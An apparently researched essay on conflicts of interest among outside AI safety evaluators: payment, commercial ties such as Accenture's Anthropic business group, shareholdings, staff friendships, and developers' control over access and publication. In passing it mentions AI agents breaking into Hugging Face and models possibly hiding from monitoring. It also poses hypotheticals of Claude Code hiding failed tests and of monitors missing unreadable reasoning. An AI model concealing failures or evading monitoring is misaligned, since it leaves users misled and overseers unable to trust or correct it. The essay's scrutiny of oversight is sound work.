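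Their main measure is the risk ratio, which is how often a finding occurred in sponsored studies divided by how often it occurred in the others. The ratio was 1.27 for favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 40 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 51 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), although Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as low quality and the evidence on results as moderate. Only four papers compared findings about harm, and the confidence interval for their combined ratio, 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show much.

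The sponsored studies did as well as the others on random allocation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry sponsorship brings a bias that the standard checklists for judging a trial don't detect.

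Some of the difference may have innocent causes. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists explanations that Lexchin and colleagues proposed in 2003. The first is that companies may fund trials of drugs they already believe to be better, in which case the favourable results would be true. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* similarly notes that companies may have a higher success rate than publicly funded researchers because they invest heavily in developing a drug.

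Other explanations are less flattering to companies, though none requires falsified data. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or give the competitor at too low a dose. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials from three leading journals. Industry-funded researchers were more likely to compare a drug with a placebo or with nothing. A company can also leave disappointing trials unpublished.

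One way to separate these explanations is to compare trials of the same two drugs that had different funders. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* did this for statins, which lower cholesterol. Among industry-sponsored trials, the odds of a significant result in favour of the drug under test were about 20 times higher when its own maker funded the trial, though the confidence interval ran from 4 to 93. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used a larger set of trials, on antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth was the only funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, compared with one of the three trials with other funders.

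Drugs appeared 49% more effective when their own manufacturer sponsored the trial than when somebody else tested them against the same competitors. Most of this gap disappeared once Oostrom added unpublished trials, so it came mainly from companies' choices about what to publish. In the features she could observe, she found no sign that companies had rigged trial lengths, doses or the mix of patients. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register their trials in advance. Oostrom also confirmed two of the other explanations, that companies test better drugs and that they pick weaker competitors. A raw comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials, like the one in the Cochrane review, therefore mixes several effects.

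*Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018), however, found no evidence that industry-funded trials in intensive care gave more favourable results. Company money seems to matter more in some branches of medicine than in others, which is a reason for caution about applying any figure to AI.

### Deliberate and unconscious bias

A reviewer who is too lenient with a client may know it, or may sincerely believe her own report. Duflo and colleagues trace the second idea to articles from 1997 and 2002 by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and others, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. In 2006, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman gave an account of unconscious bias in auditors.

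An accountant may have to estimate how many of a client's unpaid invoices will be settled, with no document that contains the answer. Over several years of friendly meetings, the client has given her a reason for every late payment. She may give the client a little more credit than a stranger would, and she could honestly swear that she never thought about her fee. If many auditors are like her, penalties for dishonesty won't do much good, because these auditors don't think they are being dishonest.

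One reply is that auditors respond to incentives so quickly that their bias must be within their control. Evidence from Gujarat supports this. The same audit firms gave fairly honest reports at some plants and false ones at others in the same season. Auditors who had just faced a back-check also became more careful with their paying clients, which suggests they feared getting caught. And an auditor who makes up a reading without climbing the chimney surely does so knowingly.

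I'd not expect this to settle the matter for other kinds of review.

The reform cut the tie between plant and auditor and raised the risk of exposure at the same time, so the auditors may also have lost some sympathy for their clients. Self-deception is much harder with a pollution reading than with an accountant's estimate. Unconscious bias may be easier to find in sponsored drug studies whose conclusions don't match their results, because a researcher has to choose words to describe a modest benefit and may sincerely find it impressive.

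AI evaluators do both kinds of work. An evaluator who reports 500 attempts to break a model's safeguards after making 50 is lying, and anyone with the logs could prove it. An evaluator who reads a record of a model deleting a file and decides that the model did so by mistake is making a judgement more like the accountant's. Penalties and spot checks should work fairly well against lies but would do less about biased judgement, which probably depends more on how close the evaluator has grown to the developer's staff.

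### What carries over to AI evaluation

The sizes of these effects don't apply to AI. A market in which auditors sold reports for less than the measurements cost is a poor guide to how often AI evaluators slant their findings. The direction of the effect is a better guide, since payment was associated with leniency among auditors, rating agencies and most of the drug researchers. Even the direction is a little uncertain in AI, because a developer may sometimes welcome an alarming report about its model's capabilities.

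All of these studies also had a standard for checking results. Engineers could measure the same chimney again, researchers could see whether a bond defaulted, and antidepressant trials share standard outcomes. AI evaluators have no settled measure of a correct finding. Kalkar and colleagues describe the evaluators' methods as still maturing and cite reports that developers have demanded extremely fast turnaround, which makes it hard to tell a lenient review from a rushed one.

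Back-checks would be easier in AI than in Gujarat in one respect, because a factory's smoke changes from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test. The second team could confirm that the first had reported its scores accurately, but it would have more trouble showing that the first team's tests were hard enough. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be riskier. If they earned more for agreeing with the second team, they would have a reason to copy its methods, and an evaluator who found a danger the second team had missed would lose money.

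The small number of evaluators and developers is another problem for random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, but if only four evaluators are qualified to test a model for some danger, random assignment will soon send each of them back to the same developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation can work better in a market with few firms, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning reviewers for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business. That would suit an embedded evaluator, although a longer stay also gives the evaluator and the developer's staff more time to become friends.

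Credit ratings are a closer match to AI evaluation than pollution audits are, since a few agencies sell judgements to clients with a lot of bargaining power. S&P raised its ratings only where the fee or the issuer's need was greatest. If AI evaluators behave similarly, leniency would appear mainly in the largest contracts and in verdicts on models close to a developer's limit for safe release. Routine reviews might show no effect, so an average over all reviews could hide a serious problem in the few that matter most.

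The drug trials are most relevant to the developers' choices. Most of the gap Oostrom measured came from the choice of which trials to publish, and every published trial could have been honest. A developer could mislead readers in the same way by leaving an outside test out of its system card, even if its evaluators are honest.

None of these studies looked at AI. To test the effect of payment there directly, researchers could give the same version of a model to evaluators the developer pays and to others it doesn't, with equal time and access, and compare how many problems each group reports. Anthropic's plan to use evaluators under several funding arrangements might produce a rough version of this comparison, but with only two or three evaluators, a difference in their reports could easily come from skill or method. The economists in Gujarat could rule that out because they watched the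 same firms work under both systems, so an AI study would ideally have each evaluator do some reviews paid for by a developer and others funded from elsewhere.

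## Other business, shareholdings and personal ties

An evaluator that reviews a model for free or for a fair fixed fee can still have reasons to want a particular result. Its parent company may sell the developer's products. Someone involved in the review may own shares whose value depends on the findings. Its staff may have worked for the developer, hope to work there, or be married to one of the developer's employees. Its donors may also be paying for a campaign that an alarming report would help.

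Outsiders can find commercial partnerships much more easily than friendships, because companies announce partnerships in press releases.

### Commercial business outside the review

A reviewer has other business with a developer if it sells the developer something besides the review, buys from the developer, or sells products jointly with it. The developer could punish a harsh report by taking that business elsewhere. Even if the developer doesn't retaliate, the report could put customers off a product that the reviewer sells.

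Accenture faces both risks. In December 2025, nine months before Accenture became Anthropic's embedded evaluator, the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice within Accenture that has its own teams and sells services built around Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this the company's largest deployment ever. The two companies also launched a joint product for heads of IT departments and planned to invest together in a centre for designing more such products.

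Suppose Accenture's Faculty team discovers that Claude Code sometimes hides a failed test from the programmer using it. If Faculty publishes this, Accenture's clients will soon ask its salespeople about it. Faculty could feel some pressure not to publish even if Anthropic threatened no one.

The researchers' letter of September 2026 covers this situation. The signatories wrote that evaluators should not be paid based on their findings, should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, and "should not have other significant commercial business with them", The Straits Times reported. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentioned this last condition alongside the business group and said the relationship "deserves attention". Neither company seems to have responded to this point publicly.

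When Anthropic announced Accenture's appointment, it presented the firm's commercial experience as a qualification, saying that Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety. That is a good reason to have Accenture test how a model behaves inside a bank, but a weaker one to have it judge whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, a task Anthropic also expects of embedded evaluators.

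In October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass this test and fail the researchers', because a company of its size hardly depends on Anthropic but may still do significant business with it. The researchers' test seems better, since a company can badly want to keep a client it could survive without.

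An outsider can't easily tell whether the business is "significant". Thirty thousand trained staff sounds like a lot, but Szkutak (2025), in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, reported that Accenture declined to comment on the money. Accenture did confirm a three-year term. If that term began with the announcement, it ends in late 2028, and the companies would be negotiating a renewal in the middle of the five years over which they plan to invest in evaluation.

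Accenture also has reason to be strict and find flaws early, because it installs Claude in its clients' systems and would share the blame if the model misbehaved there. But it could protect those clients by reporting flaws to Anthropic privately, so it has less reason to make them public. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That makes it less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it would still lose business if its findings frightened clients away from both.

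### Shares in developers and evaluators

An evaluator who owns shares in the developer gains if a favourable report raises their value, and one who owns shares in a rival may gain from a harsh report. A developer can also own part of an evaluation company, which might give the developer some influence over how that company behaves. Companies usually announce their larger investments, but outsiders often can't learn the size of a stake or what shares individual employees own.

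On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic is one of its investors.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic as a participant in the 2025 funding round and quotes Amodei calling interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* describes the investment as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. The amount is less certain. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, puts it at $1 million, citing the news site The Information.

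If that figure is right, Anthropic's $1 million bought less than 2% of Goodfire, because the whole $50 million round bought only part of the company. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives a valuation of $1.25 billion in its next round, in February 2026, which would make the stake worth less than $25 million. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among the investors in that round, though Anthropic may well have kept its original shares.

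Menlo Ventures may be a more important link than the $1 million. It led Goodfire's 2025 round, and one of its partners joined Goodfire's board. It also runs a fund with Anthropic that had already provided some of Goodfire's earliest money. Searching the list of shareholders only for Anthropic's name would miss most of these ties.

Anthropic's stake in Goodfire counts as a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, because it creates some risk that Goodfire will be too hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. That risk seems small, because Anthropic's investment had been public for more than a year when OpenAI chose Goodfire, and the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers, who can check them. Leaks are a more realistic worry, since Goodfire's staff will see data from inside OpenAI's training runs. There is no sign that any such information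 has reached Anthropic.

Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI probably matters more. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price under discussion was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家's account of the report, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

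That plan makes OpenAI a potential large customer, and perhaps a future buyer, of the company assessing it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Goodfire's larger financial interest is in pleasing OpenAI, although Anthropic's shares in Goodfire, considered alone, would suggest that it would be too harsh.

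### METR's ties to Anthropic

Career ties include past jobs at a developer, job offers and hopes of an offer. Personal ties include marriages, romances and friendships. An evaluator who has lunch with a developer's engineers every week may find it hard to write that the engineers were careless, as may a student red-teamer who hopes for a job there. Outsiders can look up most people's past jobs, but they usually depend on the evaluator to disclose other ties.

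METR discloses some of its ties to AI developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes its statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

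Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself from judging Anthropic if its staff had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally count as conflicted. The comparison is fair, but METR's statement doesn't show how many of its staff have such ties, or whether those people work on reviews of Anthropic. The objection would be much weaker if METR gave that work only to people without close friends at Anthropic.

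David Sacks complained about METR's ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. According to The Straits Times, METR answered that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That would be a good answer to a charge of direct payment, but it doesn't address friendships, which METR had already acknowledged, or investors who aren't executives.

In September 2026, Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a more detailed version of the charge about investors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays his claim that Anthropic shares connected with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote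 that the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation.

The foundation's shareholding in Anthropic is confirmed, but the claim that it pays for METR's work is not. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Even if some of that money reached METR, any influence would be indirect. The foundation's managers would have to care about the share price when choosing grants, and METR would have to notice and respond. The managers could have reason to care even if they didn't stand to profit personally, because a fall in Anthropic's value would leave the foundation with less to give away.

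An outsider would struggle to trace such a link. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, another foundation Bass mentions, lists hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories. It doesn't list Anthropic, and might not even if Good Ventures owned part of the company.

### The dispute over a small field

Some critics think the whole field of AI evaluation is too close to the developers. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* makes this criticism of Apollo, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its writer, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, wants evaluators to have a different culture, different friends and different career prospects from developers. The writer argues that people with the same background will worry about the same failures and run the same tests.

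The essay gives several examples. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and senior people at the UK institute came from the same two companies. The head of safety at the American institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. By the definition used here, the writer also has a secondary interest, since the essay urges people who fund evaluators to consider giving the money to ControlAI, though this doesn't make the examples wrong.

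One reader pointed out that American financial regulators also hire from Wall Street, because few other people understand the work, and said critics should attack particular decisions instead of inferring harm from who knows whom. Another complained that the shared house was nine years in the past and that mentioning it was innuendo. A third thought some overlap was to be expected in a small field. The writer replied that people who choose to live together are more likely to share views, even if that proves nothing about any one of them. The writer added that outsiders have to use such clues because people conceal things and documents take time to obtain.

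Much of this disagreement comes from treating a statement that someone has a conflict of interest as an accusation of misconduct. An expert's close friendships with the people under review create a risk even if nobody has suppressed a finding.

The objectors are right, though, that some ties create much more risk than others. Having shared a house nine years ago should count for much less than a current marriage or a pending job application. A past job can also bias an expert for or against a developer, since some former employees remain loyal and others left because they thought the developer was reckless.

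### Whether expertise requires such ties

People mostly gain experience training the most advanced models at the few companies that build them, so an evaluator with no former employees of those companies on its staff would probably miss things. For example, a former engineer might know that teams tend to switch off a slow monitoring tool when a training run falls behind schedule, and so ask for the records from those weeks.

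An evaluator who used to work for an AI developer gained her expertise from that job. She doesn't gain more by still holding shares in the company, having just applied for a job there or having a husband on its safety team. Evaluators could therefore drop many of their current ties to developers and keep most of their expertise. Rules could require them to sell their shares or stay out of a particular review, but couldn't reasonably require them to give up their friends.

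A single evaluator may be unable to avoid every serious tie, but evaluators with different ties can check each other. METR takes no fee and has no business group with Anthropic, but some of its staff have friends at AI companies. Accenture probably has fewer such friendships and much more business with AI companies. If both looked at the same evidence and found Anthropic's safeguards adequate, neither friendship nor sales would explain their agreement very well. Anthropic has started to give METR's team employee-like access, and is also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This variety, like mixed funding, will help only if the evaluators' work overlaps.

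One reader of the ControlAI adviser's essay hoped for a competent evaluation team with no ties to the social circle around the developers. Such a team might notice an assumption that everyone inside the circle shares. It would also need time to learn the work, and might soon form ties to the circle itself.

### Shared funders

An evaluator can also share a donor with a group that benefits from particular findings. Anton Leicht writes that many prominent evaluators get their money from the same sources as supposedly independent policy groups that want laws to rely on evaluations. He argues that these groups are therefore "in effect advocating for their sister organisations' ongoing funding and employment". The study of system cards presented at ICML found that evaluators' funding was unusually concentrated, which fits part of his account, but it doesn't show that the same donors pay for advocacy.

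Suppose a foundation gives $3 million to an evaluator and $2 million to a campaign for mandatory testing of AI models. The evaluator then finds that the newest models are much less dangerous than feared. If it says so plainly, the campaign loses its best argument and the foundation may see less need for either grant. The evaluator could work this out without anyone at the foundation mentioning it. Outsiders could spot the connection by comparing the two organisations' donor lists, if both publish them with amounts.

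Such a pattern can have an innocent explanation. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous will naturally want to fund both efforts to measure the danger and campaigns for laws against it, much as a cancer charity might fund tobacco research and campaign for a smoking ban. But many researchers whom the charity doesn't fund can repeat its tobacco studies, which is rarely true of tests on a frontier model.

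Leicht's main example is Dan Hendrycks, who leads an AI safety group in California and helped draft the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, while he was involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. A law that increased demand for testing could have brought such a company customers. Leicht says the problem was eventually remedied but arguably reduced political support in the meantime. He does not claim that Gray Swan's interests changed anything in the bill, and Hendrycks could easily have supported it on its merits.

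Leicht would separate doing evaluations from campaigning to make them compulsory. Evaluators would become more like ordinary businesses, with less of a mission, and government institutes or civic groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and direct their work. This would weaken the suspicion that evaluators exaggerate dangers to support a cause, but they might also have less reason to resist a client who wants a convenient answer. Much would depend on who actually did the hiring, because if developers did it, evaluators would again rely on them for repeat business.

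### Strong beliefs about AI risk

Many evaluators took up the work because they believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. To decide whether this belief is a conflict of interest, it helps to ask what they would gain from a particular finding. An evaluator who fears that a model could help someone start a pandemic gains nothing from finding that it can, and would presumably be relieved to find that it can't. Her belief therefore isn't a secondary interest, though it may still bias her.

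If strong beliefs counted as a conflict of interest, hardly anyone who knew the subject could serve. The rule would have to exclude people who are sure the danger is imaginary as well as those who are sure it is real. It would also reward people for hiding their opinions.

A belief can create a conflict of interest when someone's income or reputation depends on it. A researcher who has spent ten years predicting disaster could lose credibility if the models keep proving harmless, and a consultant whose business is built on telling clients that the fears are overblown could lose work if the models prove dangerous.

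Beliefs can also distort what people report when no personal gain is involved. In the discussion of *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, one reader argued that sharing selected information that makes people take AI risk seriously can be more cooperative than sharing unbiased information. The reader admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions, and nothing suggests that any evaluator follows it. But an evaluator who did could mislead the public with no money at stake, while believing it was the right thing to do.

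Critics disagree about which way evaluators lean. Leicht fears that they have incentives to produce dramatic results, while the ControlAI adviser complains that they avoid discussing extinction. The adviser reports that a search for the word found no results on the UK institute's site, two on METR's and one on Apollo's. Complaints from both sides don't prove that evaluators are neutral, since some may exaggerate what models can do while others may be too polite about what developers are doing.

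Evaluators may also share a developer's beliefs. Anthropic's leaders say that AI is dangerous and that their company should build it carefully. An evaluator who agrees may test thoroughly whether Anthropic is careful enough but never ask whether it should be training the model at all. Recusal would not solve this, because the evaluator has no personal interest to declare. It would help more if evaluators with opposing beliefs agreed, before anyone ran a test, on which results would count as evidence of danger and which as evidence of safety. Sceptics and worried evaluators would then both find it harder to dismiss results that contradict their beliefs.

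## Control over access and publication

An evaluator with no financial, business or personal ties to a developer can still need its help. Anyone can subscribe to a chatbot after its release, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model, its training records, or access to engineers who can explain why the team dropped a test.

### What evaluators need from developers

Outside evaluators often need more than a copy of the model. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) wrote that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have improved, or they might have learned to hide from the company's monitoring. METR called this "impossible to validate" through the usual pre-release testing, because it takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) wrote that deeper access and broader analysis had let it state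 a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Evaluators also need time and complete records. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported on a July attack in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI had invited them back, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was still too much to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

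An evaluator also needs legal permission to publish. People given inside access to a company normally sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company can sue them if they break it. A contract can even forbid disclosure of the relationship itself, as one did for a time with OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark.

Evaluators usually want to be invited back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said, with unusual frankness, that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR takes no fee from OpenAI, so the pressure came from access alone. The worry was also more public-spirited than the hope of a fee, since other evaluators and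 the public would lose if developers stopped inviting outsiders. It still encourages leniency, and readers can't tell which sentences it changed.

Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. For a long time, they had no right to that access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement by METR that it had tried informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but didn't yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access. A developer could end an informal arrangement by no longer responding.

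### Confidentiality and editorial control

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Their systems contain customers' conversations, lawyers' advice and unfixed security holes. An evaluator's staff might also take a valuable training method to a rival or let it be stolen. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for running public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

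A company can prevent many leaks without changing what the evaluator writes, though the precautions can be awkward. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in the summer of 2026 in which METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

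Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block what a reviewer publishes. A broad enough confidentiality clause can give a company the same power. An embedded evaluator learns nearly everything from inside the company, so if the clause covers everything the company hasn't published, the evaluator needs its consent for almost every useful sentence. It therefore matters who decides what is confidential and on what grounds, and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something has been left out.

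The hardest cases arise when the evidence for a finding is also a trade secret. Suppose a developer redesigns its model to do most of its reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read. The new design puts the company a year ahead of its rivals, but staff can no longer monitor the model's reasoning for plans to misbehave. An evaluator tests the remaining safeguards on 100 planted examples of bad behaviour and finds that they miss 40.

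The company could fairly ask the evaluator to leave out the design and any examples that would reveal it. The published report could still state that staff can't read most of the model's reasoning, that the safeguards missed 40 cases in 100, and that the evaluator withheld part of the explanation at the company's request. Readers would have to take more on trust, but they would know about the danger. If the company also removed the 40 misses or insisted on replacing them with a phrase like "monitoring continues to evolve", it would be exercising editorial control.

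Rivals would learn even from the shorter report that such a design works, which may be the most valuable information in it, so publishing the finding gives away part of the secret. Somebody has to decide whether the public's need to know outweighs the company's loss, and if the company decides, it will probably find the loss too great. An evaluator can still give the public some warning if it may announce that it has an important finding about monitoring and that the company won't let it publish the details. Many contracts forbid even that announcement.

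### Terms METR had accepted earlier

METR's past arrangements show how much these terms can vary for a single evaluator. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist of assurances that METR had used, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. For a 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR saw five passages that are not in the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion rests on evidence that the public can't see, so that readers can tell which conclusions they must take on trust.

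In the spring of 2026 METR ran a pilot with several developers and published the results as an industry-wide report. The participants had no right to approve it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a meaningful improvement, because some companies had previously required METR to submit certain reports for approval. But the companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR didn't tell readers about every redaction. A company could also leave the pilot silently if it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR conceded that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

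If a company withdraws from a pilot without disclosure, the published report can mislead readers even if everything in it is true. For example, if five companies joined and the one with the worst record withdrew, the report on the other four would look reassuring, and outsiders would not know that a fifth had taken part.

METR had deeper access in the summer pilot at OpenAI, but under stricter publication terms. OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something, though they said they expected more openness in future.

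The terms for the Hugging Face report were better, since METR could tell readers about redactions that mattered. METR (2026) also mentioned a point that METR and OpenAI couldn't agree how to describe, and said that METR had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. These changes may well have made the report more accurate, because OpenAI knew its own systems best, but they may also have softened it. Without the earlier draft, readers have to rely on METR's account, which has some credibility because METR volunteered the information.

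### The negotiations in October 2026

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The sources said that the companies feared losing trade secrets and were demanding strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

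The companies were also discussing how to stop leaks. One source said they might have employees watch the embedded teams at work, and might bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an engineer may not admit to a mistake in front of a colleague sent to observe. And because so few people are qualified, a ban on working for two companies at once would make it harder for anyone to compare the companies.

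Reuters also saw a contract of a kind already in use, which can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Reuters noted that most businesses ask the same of firms they work with. But a firm that evaluates a dangerous model might have a duty to warn the public, which a payroll auditor usually doesn't have.

Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said the evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the reviewers learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

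Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic acknowledged a right to approve newcomers, and OpenAI's reply leaves unclear what control it wanted over parts of a text. The report doesn't prove bad faith, since companies often open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. The unnamed sources may also have had an interest in embarrassing the companies during the talks. The report does show that the promises made in September hadn't settled the matter, and no law or common standard settled it either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leading developers signed with President Trump in late September, includes independent evaluation but doesn't set out how evaluators should do it.

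### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that was much closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

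Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. The day before the arrangement was announced, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow publication without long delays, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

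Reuters' fuller article says that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the model's basic design) are off limits to METR. An earlier version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says instead that Anthropic may redact what METR publishes in these areas, and mentions only certain details of the architecture. The difference could matter a lot. In the invented case of the unreadable reasoning, an evaluator who could see the design but not publish it could still warn readers about its effects, while one who couldn't see it would have to work out from the model's behaviour that something had changed.

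METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers, which Reuters describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

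The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio must submit its report to Anthropic, which will then decide whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier. A trial period is sensible before a company lets outsiders read its internal files, but Anthropic can find out whether SecureBio keeps secrets without also approving its conclusions.

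Anthropic said that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. These partners apparently include Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic pays. If so, Faculty has less freedom to publish than METR, which refuses payment from Anthropic. Both the payment and the narrower publication rights would be reasons for readers to be more cautious about a favourable report from Faculty than about one from METR.

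Anthropic compared the agreement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, thinks the comparison works against the company because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of procedure, while six people reading everything that an employee can read will spend most of their time keeping up. Unlike METR, bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't end their access if it dislikes their conclusions.

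### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

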